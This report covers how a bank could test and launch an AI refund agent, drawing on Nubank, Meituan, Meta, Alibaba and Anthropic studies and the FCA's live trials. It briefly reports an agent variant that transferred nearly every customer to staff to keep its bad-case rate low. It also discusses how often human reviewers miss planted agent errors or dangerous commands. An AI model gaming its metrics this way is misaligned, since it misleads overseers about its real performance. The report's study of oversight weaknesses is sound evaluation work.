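Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, has compared offline and live results for its customer-service agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detail about an agent that answers "Where is my card?" The agent can look up the customer's details, track the delivery and order a replacement card.

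The team removed identifying details from past conversations and had three analysts label each one pass or fail on a particular test, with the majority deciding the label. The team then tried to reproduce the labels with a model judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Software repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions using the analysts' written explanations, and the team measured the judge's accuracy on the 30% of cases it had held back.

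| What the judge checks | Labelled cases | Accuracy if it always gave the commonest label | Accuracy with first instructions | Accuracy with final instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in replacing a card | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Whether the agent collected the address properly | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Whether the agent checked the delivery data | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Whether replies were concise | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

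A fifth test covered whether the agent had fully resolved the problem, but Gupta and colleagues report no accuracy for it.

The address test shows why the rewriting helped. Under the first instructions, the judge marked the agent down for not collecting an address even when the customer didn't need a new card. The final instructions grew from 12 lines to about 80 and covered such cases. But the judge's 89% accuracy comes from only about 27 held-back conversations. It got 24 right, three more than if it had always given the most common label. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 96%.

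Gupta and colleagues used kappa to compare judge models with each other, not with the analysts. On the card-replacement test, kappa between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version rose from 0 to 0.745 after the rewriting, and kappa between GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950. This shows that the new instructions were clearer, but the judges could still agree on wrong answers, since all seven were OpenAI models and may share blind spots. If the main judge failed about as many conversations as the analysts did, the accuracies in the table imply a kappa with the analysts of roughly 0.45 to 0.68, below the 0.8 mark above which Gupta and colleagues consider agreement high.

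Nubank launched each new variant of the card-delivery agent to 1% of traffic and then increased that share. Its two main measures were the self-service rate, which is the share of requests resolved without staff, and the transactional net promoter score. To calculate that score, Nubank asked customers just after a chat how likely they were to recommend the company, then subtracted the share of critics from the share of enthusiasts.

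| Agent | Gain in recommendation score | Recommendation score compared with human experts | Gain in self-service rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 | +29 |
| Debt management | +40 | −23.6 | +2.9 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | −7.1 | +7.5 |
| Card management | +38.3 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −6.2 | −1.5 |

All figures are in percentage points. The gains for card delivery are large partly because the original agent could only search help articles and transfer the customer to staff.

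The debt agent finds a customer's overdue loan, works out possible instalment plans and guides the customer through them. It improved by 40 points but finished 23.6 points behind human experts. The real gap may be wider, because Nubank's agents hand off cases they are unsure about, so the experts probably get harder ones.

### Can Nubank predict live results from offline scores?

Gupta and colleagues argue that offline results can predict what happens with real customers. Two variants of the card-delivery agent had failure rates 20 to 25 points lower than the original in offline tests, and they also had the largest live gains in recommendation score. Another variant barely improved in either setting.

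This is encouraging, but it comes from about ten variants of one agent, and many of them built on earlier ones, so they don't amount to ten independent tests. Some of the changes were also so large that almost any sensible test would have detected them, such as letting the agent send a new card when before it could only promise to get a person to help.

Nubank also used the offline scores to reject unpromising agent variants before launch, so it has no live results for those that scored worst and cannot tell whether customers would have liked some of them.

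The relationship between offline results and results with real customers seems to vary by type of work. The debt agent's offline failures fell by only 3.5 points, while its recommendation score rose by 40 points. A bank would have predicted a gain of about 6 points from the card-delivery results.

For a refund agent, the biggest problem is that satisfaction scores barely reflect rare losses. If one customer in 10,000 loses money and goes from promoter to detractor, the Net Promoter Score falls by 0.02 points, which is too little for a survey to detect. If the agent mistakenly refunds a customer twice, the company loses money, but the customer may still give the agent the highest rating.

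### Meituan's CARE study

CARE comes from Meituan, a Chinese company whose food-delivery service operates in seven markets, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. Its agents handle refunds, compensation and late orders. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4, the model behind its existing agent, with a smaller one of its own. Each new version had to get through four checks:

1. **Simulation.** The agent handles 559 invented cases based on the company's current procedures. It passes a case only if it takes the required steps, does nothing forbidden and leaves the order in the right state. Saying that it has paid a refund does not count.
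2. **Inspection.** An outside model examines every decision in those simulated conversations, including the wording of replies. An independent reviewer has to confirm each suspected bad case.
3. **Online comparison.** The new version and GPT-5.4 serve different customers during the same period, and the company compares their ratings.
4. **Human approval.** A named owner decides whether to release it.

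A version moves on to the online comparison only if the average of its simulation accuracy and its share of cases without a confirmed bad decision is at least as high as the current version's.

| Version | Simulation accuracy | Confirmed bad cases | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 |
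| V3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 |
| V5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

The final version, V5, failed about 33 of the 559 simulated cases, compared with 18 for GPT-5.4. Yet its rate of confirmed bad cases was less than half as high, at 1.97% compared with 4.60%. Both results can be right because the simulation and the inspection measure different things. An agent that misleads a customer about a delivery but then pays the correct refund passes the simulation and fails the inspection. An agent can also fail to resolve a case without making any decision that a reviewer would call bad.

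A low rate of bad cases is therefore not enough by itself. Jiang and colleagues trained a variant that immediately transferred nearly every customer to staff. It had bad cases in only 1.88% of conversations, a lower rate than V5's, because it made so few decisions, but its simulation accuracy was 15.1%.

Averaging the two scores exposes this kind of agent, but it gives a failed refund and a clumsy reply the same weight. V5 (96.07) and GPT-5.4 (96.10) have nearly the same average. A bank would do better to weight each failure by its cost.

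The bad cases all come from simulated conversations, so the 1.97% is not a failure rate with real customers. It is also probably an undercount, since the inspectors confirm only cases that the first screening finds. Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones. The studies that replaced the simulator with people found a large gap between the two.

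The live results followed the offline ones only loosely. From V0 to V1, bad cases fell by about a third, but the satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 widened from 4.6 points to 8.0. V3 had the best simulation accuracy of the six but still trailed in live use. Both kinds of result improved over the whole series, but any two measures that improve over time will appear to move together.

V5's 1.7-point lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.47). Based on that p-value, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 points worse to 6 points better. For refunds and compensation, the work closest to a bank's, V5 trailed by 3.3 points, but there were too few ratings to conclude much. The company still had good commercial reasons to switch, since full replacement cuts the cost of serving an order by 70.5%.

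### When an offline score points the wrong way

Meta has compared many more pairs of offline and live results. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied 27 randomised experiments on one of the company's conversational assistants. For the offline test, they cut 4,832 recorded conversations at a chosen turn and had each new version of the assistant write the next reply. A model trained on past behaviour then estimated how likely the user was to return within six hours.

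The researchers finalized their corrected scoring formula before the last eight experiments, which contained 113 comparisons between a new version and an existing one. The raw score predicted a clear difference in 72 of these comparisons. It was right in 24 and predicted the wrong direction in 31. In the other 17, the live experiment found no clear difference. The corrected formula predicted a clear difference in 75 comparisons. It was right in 58 and never predicted the wrong direction.

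Most of the improvement came from recording whether the new version used a more or less capable class of model than the old one. When the classes differed, the corrected formula was right in 33 of 33 predictions, compared with 1 of 32 for the raw score. When both versions used the same class, it was right in 25 of 42, hardly better than the raw score's 23 of 40. A bank that changes a prompt or a tool is usually comparing two similar versions that use the same class of model.

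Li and colleagues also tried letting a simulated user continue the conversation after the cut. In one set of 130 comparisons, a score for agreement with the live results rose from 68% to 82% after three simulated turns, then fell to 76% after eight. The gain on a larger set was smaller and could have been due to chance. It may therefore be worth adding a few simulated turns to a replay test, but probably not a long simulated ending.

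The outcome in this study was engagement, which is a poor measure of how well a refund agent works. A bank customer who comes back within six hours may be doing so because the refund never arrived. Li and colleagues recommend using their score to choose which versions to test in a live experiment, but still rely on the experiment to decide what to launch.

### How large should a canary release be?

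The right canary size depends on the failure the bank wants to detect. If the refund agent's overall error rate rises from 4% to 6%, a month-long canary at 1% of traffic has about an 85% chance of detecting the increase, provided staff check every case. Detecting rare failures takes far more cases. The table covers a failure that affects 1 case in 10,000.

| Share of traffic | Cases a month | Chance of at least one failure in a month | Time for a 95% chance of at least one |
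|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10% | 30 months |
| 10% | 10,000 | 63% | 3 months |
| 50% | 50,000 | 99% | 18 days |
| 100% | 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 9 days |

A bank could run a 1% canary for four weeks, see no problems, and still know almost nothing about this failure. Once the agent handled all the traffic, the failure would occur about ten times a month. These times also assume that somebody notices each failure.

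As in earlier tests, the bank can over-sample rare types of case. If it sends the agent a fifth of all refunds to new accounts, the agent handles 100 a month instead of about five, and staff can check each one before the money leaves the bank. The bank should choose customers at random within each type of case and keep each customer with the same system throughout a dispute.

The bank should compare the canary's results with those for customers whom staff served in the same weeks, as in Meituan's trials. If it compares December's canary with November's results, it may blame the agent for problems caused by the Christmas rush.

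### When to stop it

Any failure that would have blocked the launch, such as a double payment, should also stop a canary the first time it happens. For ordinary errors, the bank needs a stopping rule that allows for chance variation.

Checking every day for a statistically significant difference is a common mistake. Each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and after 20 checks the chance of at least one is about 25%. Mistaking a bad agent for a good one is more dangerous, and managers who check every day and expand the agent as soon as the figures look good will sometimes do this.

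Sequential analysis avoids this by building repeated checks into the rule. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it for quality control. Suppose the bank accepts an error rate of 4% and wants to stop at 8%, with a 5% chance of a mistake in either direction:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. After each error, add ln(0.08/0.04), or 0.693.
3. After each correct case, add ln(0.92/0.96), or −0.043.
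4. If the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, stop the canary.
5. If it falls to −2.94, let the agent move to the next stage.

Five errors in a row at the start would stop the agent, and about 70 correct cases in a row would pass it. On average, the rule needs about 160 cases if the true error rate is 8% and 200 if it is 4%. A test with a fixed number of cases would need about 370 to give the same protection. At 33 cases a day, the bank would usually have its answer within a week.

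The calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant and that staff grade each case promptly. If complaints are the only evidence, the total will look good for weeks even if the agent performs badly. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) therefore treats the length of the comparison period and the size of the drop that triggers a rollback as settings to test by experiment, rather than setting them by convention.

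*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for stating explicitly when a test must stop and who has the authority to stop it. It also recommends recording the exact versions, the start and end times, the number of cases, every alert, the reason for any rollback and any steps taken to repair the harm. A bank would need this information to find the customers whom a faulty version had served. For agents that change records, the paper suggests that shadow mode or human approval may be more suitable than a live canary.

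### What payment pilots have shown

Companies have started live trials of agents that make payments, but most published results show only that a payment can go through. EMARKETER's *Santander, Mastercard complete first AI-executed commerce payment* describes a transaction on Santander's live systems, within limits the bank and the customer had set in advance. FinTech Global's *Visa pilots prove secure AI-driven payments are ready for mainstream use* reports hundreds of controlled transactions. Even if there were 500 and all of them succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 600 failures a month for the imaginary bank.

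*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two newer pilots. In one, from Visa, BILL and Billtrust, agents pay invoices that the buyer has approved. In the other, a Hyundai Card agent manages a euro account at J.P. Morgan and can request currency trades. J.P. Morgan's agent checks each request against a digitally signed mandate, then carries it out, refuses it or passes it to a person. Daly gives no failure rates for either pilot.

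Far more data exist for tiny payments between programs. Visa counts 109.6 million transactions on x402, a system for such payments, worth about $15.0 million in total, or roughly 14 cents each. That volume is enough to reveal very rare faults. But a 14-cent payment for data has little in common with a disputed hotel bill, and the total does not show how many payments went wrong.

Live trials have been more informative about problems outside the agent. Daly reports that a fraud system may block a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, although such purchases are normal for an agent. Sadanani, in *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, writes that sellers run into many awkward cases once agents deal with live inventory, fraud checks and support queues. Some commercial failures also appear only with real customers. According to Forrester, Walmart changed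 its approach to selling through ChatGPT after disappointing results from the Instant Checkout feature.

### Is it fair to experiment on customers?

A canary release exposes some customers to a system the bank does not yet trust with all its customers. Those customers bear the risk, while the bank and later customers get most of the benefit. A person with £180 missing is in a weak position to object, because only this bank can return the money.

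The main argument for a canary release is that the alternatives may be worse. Staff make mistakes too, and a bank that skips the canary exposes all its customers at once. If the bank doesn't know whether the agent or its staff will do better, customers in the canary are not clearly worse off than those served by staff. The argument is much weaker if the bank expects the agent to be worse but cheaper.

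Firms can offer four main safeguards, and each affects what the trial can show.

The bank can ask customers to opt in to using the agent, or tell them that it is on trial and let them opt out. In Mastercard's European trials, consumers authorise the agent to buy on their behalf. Asking customers to opt in is the fairest option, but those who accept may be younger and more confident than those who refuse, so the agent's results may not hold for everyone. Telling customers about the trial and giving them an easy way to opt out keeps more of them in it.

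A £50 cap on each refund limits the harm from a wrong payment but not from a wrong refusal. During the canary release, the bank could also let the agent approve claims but allow only a clerk to reject them.

Nubank's agents transfer customers to a person when the agents lack data or confidence, and customers can contest the result. The bank has to keep everyone who asks for a person in the agent's group. If it drops them, the agent's record will improve each time an unhappy customer asks for a person.

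The bank can promise to correct any error, cover overdraft fees and pay compensation for the trouble. This helps only if the bank finds the errors, and many customers will not know that a refusal was wrong, so staff should review every canary case. Reviewing 1,000 cases a month at £4 each costs £4,000, and also provides the results used in the stopping rule.

An early canary should probably exclude some customers, such as those who are recently bereaved or struggling with debt. A wrong refusal could cause them to miss a rent payment, and a later apology and £20 would not repair that. But the bank then can't learn from the canary how the agent treats these customers, and debt management is where Nubank's agent was furthest behind its human experts. The bank can include them later, with a clerk approving each decision before the customer sees it.

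## How much human review does a launch need?

If a clerk checks some of the refund agent's decisions, the system the bank launches includes both the agent and the clerk. An oversight policy is the rule for which cases the agent finishes alone and which go to a person. Deployment reliability is the share of cases that the agent and its human reviewers together handle correctly. A bank that tests only the agent can't calculate this share, because it doesn't know how many of the agent's mistakes the clerks will catch.

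*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Pan and colleagues that 74% of deployed agent systems rely mainly on human evaluation. But workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken human review. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, therefore treats review as a control that needs its own evidence that it works.

### How READY chooses a policy

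Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, set out a method for deciding how much review an agent needs. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. The method, called READY, has five steps:

1. **Define.** The firm writes its success rule, sets a target for deployment reliability and lists the oversight policies it is willing to use.
2. **Run.** The agent works through representative cases alone and states how confident it is in each result.
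3. **Choose.** Using half of the cases, the firm finds the cheapest policy that meets the target. In the simplest kind of policy, a person reviews every case in which the agent's confidence is below a chosen threshold.
4. **Freeze.** The firm fixes the policy before looking at the other half.
5. **Test.** The policy passes only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability, measured on the unseen half, reaches the target. If the firm then changes the policy, it needs new cases.

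The firm can try many thresholds on the same saved runs, because the agent has finished its work before anyone decides who should check it. For a refund, the agent must have prepared the payment but not sent it. If clerks can step in halfway through a conversation, their actions change the rest of it, so the firm has to run the agent again for each review policy.

### The formula, applied to refunds

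For this simple kind of policy, deployment reliability is:

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

Here c is the share of cases the bank accepts without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct (Chatrath and colleagues write it as a_h). Suppose the bank accepts 70% of the refund agent's cases without review, 98% of those are correct, and 95% of the reviewed cases end up correct. Reliability is (0.70 × 0.98) + (0.30 × 0.95), or 97.1%. If h falls to 80%, reliability falls to 92.6%. At 100,000 cases a month, the number of wrong results rises from 2,900 to 7,400, although the agent hasn't changed.

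An h of 0.80 does not necessarily mean that the clerks' reviews are useful. The reviewed cases are the ones that are hardest for the agent. If the agent's decision is right in 80% of them, clerks who approve everything without reading it will achieve an h of 0.80. The bank would then pay £120,000 a month for 30,000 reviews, at £4 each, that correct no errors.

To separate out the clerks' contribution to h, let w be the share of reviewed cases in which the agent is wrong, and d the share of those errors that clerks fix. If clerks never overturn a correct decision, h = (1 − w) + w·d. When w is 0.20, clerks must fix 75% of the errors for h to reach 0.95.

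The lower confidence limit also matters. Suppose the bank tests its policy on 1,000 unseen cases, and the agent finishes 700 alone and gets 14 of them wrong. Its success rate on those 700 is 98%, with a lower limit of about 96.9%. If h is still assumed to be 0.95, the best estimate of deployment reliability is 97.1% and the lower limit is 96.3%. The policy therefore passes if the target is 96%, but fails if the target is 97%, even though the best estimate is above 97%.

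### Two agents with nearly the same accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 agents and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The target was 76%, far lower than a bank would accept for refunds.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability | Lower limit | Result |
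|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Passes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Passes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Fails |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Passes only with full review |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review, mainly because its confidence scores were worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. If we pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, Sonnet 5's confidence is higher for the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values across all cases, so no threshold separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones well enough.

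Comparing two agents' review rates at one target gives only a rough measure of the gap between them. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, yet Qwen needed human review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%. Qwen had few usable thresholds, so it sent more cases to people than the target required. A bank should therefore compare agents at several targets.

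A more serious limitation is that no clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct. When they assumed 80%, the number of agents that had to send every case to a person rose from one to nine, out of 16. They also calculated the minimum share of reviewed cases that must end up correct for each chosen policy to pass, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5's policy and 80.5% for GPT-5.4's. A bank can use the same calculation to set a minimum standard for its clerks before it tests them.

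### The closest financial counterpart

The nearest equivalent in finance is fraud checking, where software gives each transaction a risk score. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses three sets of past transactions to study when the software should decide alone. Under Deng's rule, the software can approve a band of low-risk transactions only if random audits of earlier ones give evidence that the fraud rate is below a set limit. Analysts review the audited transactions and everything outside the band.

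People had to review 24.1% of online payments, 46.0% of card payments and 43.1% of cryptocurrency transactions. These figures depend heavily on the fraud limit, which was 2% for online payments and cryptocurrency and 0.1% for card payments.

The random audits matter for the refund agent too, because without them the bank has no current evidence about the 70% of cases that nobody reviews. But audits take up staff time that automation was supposed to free. For online payments, the total review load was 27.0% when 5% of transactions were audited. Auditing 10% reduced it to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed the software to approve more, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

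Deng also found that average workloads can be misleading. In the simulations, the review load averaged 46.0% of all card payments, but a team able to review half of them would have had too much work in 40.8% of the periods.

Deng's system scores transactions but does not talk to customers or choose its own steps. The audits were simulated, and Deng did not measure how often analysts are right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists the measurements that would show how often people who check financial documents are right, but it is a theoretical paper and leaves those measurements to a later study.

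### What happened when people supervised an agent at Alibaba

Both READY's clinical study and the refund example treat h as a fixed number. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that h varies. It analyses a randomised experiment from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, covering 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats.

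For two weeks, all workers handled every chat themselves. For the next 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers had an agent that handled standard problems, which made up about 6% of chats. These workers supervised the agent, took over when it had trouble, and handled their other chats as before. The remaining 345 workers continued without the agent.

Standard chats became 16.8% shorter for workers with the agent, but customers' ratings of them fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. This could have been chance, although an hourly version of the analysis found a significant rise. Ratings of the workers' other chats rose by 0.091 points, apparently because workers switched away from those chats less often.

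The agent started 11,069 chats, 65% of which were taken over by people. Wang and colleagues matched each of the 11,069 chats with a similar one that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
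| Software detected an unhappy customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| The worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

The table gives lengths as ordinary percentages. Wang and colleagues report differences in logarithms as if they were percentages. The two measures are close for small changes, but the 48% fall becomes 64.6% in logarithms. Their overall fall of 16.8% is about 15% as an ordinary percentage.

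Workers could rescue a chat when the agent had a technical problem, though it took longer. They were less successful when the customer was unhappy. They also put in less effort with unhappy customers, sending an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 for technical problems. They offered fewer solutions and asked for less information. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw these chats as hard to save because the software usually brought them in only after the customer's frustration had built up.

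The figures for unhappy customers probably exaggerate how badly the rescue went. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but which customers became angry wasn't random. The figures compare chats that had already gone wrong with similar chats that may have gone well, so ratings might have differed even with a perfect rescue. Only 446 of the 1,908 chats in that comparison had a rating.

The rise in repeat contacts is more worrying for a bank than the low ratings, because it suggests that some problems remained unsolved.

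For the refund agent, these results mean that h should depend on why a case reaches a clerk. A bank that measured its clerks only on calm customers would overestimate reliability. Suppose 25% of all cases go to review because the records or rules are unclear, with an h of 0.95, and another 5% because the customer is angry, with an h of 0.75. The total under review is still 30%, but deployment reliability is 68.6% + 23.75% + 3.75%, or 96.1%, which is one percentage point below the original estimate.

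### Reviewers who approve almost everything

The most direct tests of reviewers come from programming, where researchers can plant an error and see whether anyone notices. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden fault. The code passed the automatic checks, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. Among the misses with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence four or five out of five in 79% of cases.

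A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught a hidden fault half the time when it came in the task right after an obvious one, but in only one of 11 tasks when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the true rate could be much higher. Participants also improved from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, but a bank could easily give its clerks the same kind of feedback.

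Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test using Claude Code, a coding agent that asks the user's permission before running commands. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The block rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

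Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked on a practice system where mistakes had no real consequences. A clerk who approves real payments may be more careful, and a refund has details to check, such as an amount and a date. But if the bank's clerks caught only 13.6% of the agent's errors, h would be about 0.83. They would correct about 820 cases a month instead of 4,500, and the cost of each correction would rise from £27 to about £147.

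The automated check is a possible alternative for a bank. Human testers blocked only six commands that the check had allowed, so adding human review would have helped very little in this test. However, a plausible but wrong refund is harder to recognise than an obviously dangerous command, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Reviewers may also become less critical over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The study used no planted errors, so some of the extra approvals may have been correct. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general loosening of standards is an unlikely explanation.

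Review that has become a formality can also cause legal problems. Under the UK data protection regulator's guidance, a decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions only if human involvement is active rather than token, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*.

### When more review makes the result worse

Sending more cases to clerks for review helps only if they have time to read them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled reviewers who tire with each request and found that a policy that sends them more cases can be less safe. This result comes from a model, not an experiment with people.

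The table below uses invented figures for the refund agent, which makes 7,400 errors a month before any review. As the bank reviews more cases, its clerks see more of those errors, but they have less time for each case because the number of clerks is the same in every row.

| Cases reviewed | Errors that reach a clerk | Errors left if clerks always catch 75% | Catch rate with the same staff | Errors left with the same staff |
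|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4,500 | 4,025 | 80% | 3,800 |
| 30% | 6,000 | 2,900 | 75% | 2,900 |
| 60% | 7,000 | 2,150 | 50% | 3,900 |
| 100% | 7,400 | 1,850 | 30% | 5,180 |

If the bank hires enough clerks to keep the catch rate at 75%, full review is the most accurate policy, but it costs £400,000 a month. That is £280,000 more than reviewing 30%, and it prevents 1,050 more errors, at about £267 per error. The extra cost might make sense for £500 refunds, but not for £20 ones. With a fixed team, reviewing everything leaves more errors than reviewing 15%.

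*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem oversight saturation and warns that it can begin long before any failure gets through. A bank can't detect it by counting completed reviews, because tired clerks who approve everything still finish on time.

### Testing the reviewers

The bank can measure the catch rate by planting errors, as in the coding studies. It should do this before launch, with the clerks, screens and instructions it will use afterwards. Anthropic's test changed only the text on the screen, so approving a dangerous command did no harm. The bank can likewise show a clerk a proposed refund of £360 instead of £180, while its software blocks the false payment.

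The planted errors should include the ones that would cost the bank or its customers most:

- a second refund for a claim that the bank has already paid
- a payment to the wrong account
- a refund of a temporary hold
- a refusal based on an old deadline
- a correct decision with a false promise in the message

Clerks should know that the bank plants errors, but not when. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, clerks will stay unusually alert and the test will overstate how well they normally catch errors. Rare errors are therefore hard to test at their natural rate. If a wrong account number appears once in 500 reviews, the bank needs about 50,000 reviews to see how clerks handle 100 of them. The bank may have to plant rare errors more often and treat the result as a best case.

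The workload also has to be realistic. At eight minutes a case, a clerk can review about 55 cases in a working day. The bank could try 55, 80 and 110 cases a day with different groups, and compare the first hour of a shift with the last. It should repeat the test at month-end, when the queue is longest.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a useful set of measurements, which the bank could adapt as follows:

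| Measurement | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Missed errors | Count the planted errors that clerks approve |
| False corrections | Count the correct decisions that clerks change for the worse |
| Review time | Record the minutes spent on each case |
| Agreement | Give the same 100 cases to two clerks |
| Unresolved cases | Count the cases that clerks cannot decide |

The bank needs to count false corrections because a clerk who refuses every refund would miss no overpayments. It tests the agent on honest customers for the same reason.

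Asking clerks how confident they feel is a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen design helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The bank should also test each change to the review screen with planted errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch errors by checking outputs alone, so the screen should show the ledger as well as the agent's message.

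Handling angry customers needs a separate test, because the clerk has to take over a conversation as well as check a decision. Actors could play hotel guests, some reaching the clerk after eight useless exchanges with the agent and others after two. If the results are much worse after eight, the bank should transfer customers to the clerk sooner. It should also check that its pay scheme rewards clerks for this work. Alibaba's workers earned a quality bonus on chats they handled alone, but Wang and colleagues mention no such bonus for chats eligible for the agent.

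Once the bank has these results, it can replace the assumed h with a measured one. Suppose clerks catch 150 of 200 planted errors, a rate of 75% with a lower limit of about 70%, and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions. If the agent is wrong in 20% of reviewed cases, a cautious value for h is (0.80 × 0.99) + (0.20 × 0.70), or 0.932. The earlier test gave a lower limit of 96.9% for the cases the agent finishes alone, so deployment reliability is (0.70 × 0.969) + (0.30 × 0.932), or 95.8%. This is below the 96% target, which the policy met when h was assumed to be 0.95.

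If all 200 planted errors went to a handful of clerks, the true lower limit may be even further down, since one careless person could account for many of the misses. The bank should spread the planted errors across the whole team. If the policy still fails, the bank can give each clerk fewer cases, improve the screen or reduce the agent's authority, then test again with new cases.

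## What do regulators ask for before launch, and what do their live trials add?

A British bank that has tested its refund agent and the clerks who review the agent's work does not need a regulator's permission to launch the agent. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has consistently said that it does not intend to write rules specific to AI. It relies on general duties, mainly the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime. Another law firm, WilmerHale, interprets the Consumer Duty in its guide *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) to mean that firms should test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, including in customer servicing, and keep records of the tests. The Duty does not set a number of test cases or a pass mark.

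### How AI Live Testing works

The FCA set up AI Live Testing in 2025 to help firms whose AI systems work in demonstrations but never reach customers. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics unit, calls this "POC paralysis" in *AI Live Testing*, where POC stands for "proof of concept". Towers writes that the service is for firms that have a mature proof of concept, are ready to test it in a controlled market setting, and intend to launch soon. Firms that are still experimenting can use a separate FCA service, the Supercharged Sandbox.

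The FCA tests the whole system because it thinks a model's risks depend on how a firm uses it. Towers includes in the system the model, the setting and its main risks, the firm's governance, the role of people, the controls on inputs and outputs, and the firm's methods for evaluating all this. For the refund agent, that would cover the rented model, the £500 limit, the clerks' screen and the bank's own success rule.

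A firm goes through three phases: discovery, validation of its testing framework, and tests of the system, which include a shared evaluation. The second phase could help the imaginary bank most. If the bank's success rule covers the ledger but not what the agent promises customers, an outsider may notice before the bank runs thousands of tests under the wrong rule.

The FCA's technical partner is Advai, a London company that specialises in automated AI testing. Advai and the FCA's specialists help firms with evaluation methods, risk management and live monitoring. Taking part in the trials is voluntary, and firms can launch similar agents without doing so.

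### Who is taking part

Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both groups, so 14 different firms have taken part. The table combines the FCA's announcement of the first group with the FCA (2026) announcement of the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS |
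| Uses include | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling, help with spending and saving | Agentic payments, investment support, credit-score insights, detection of money laundering, identity checks |

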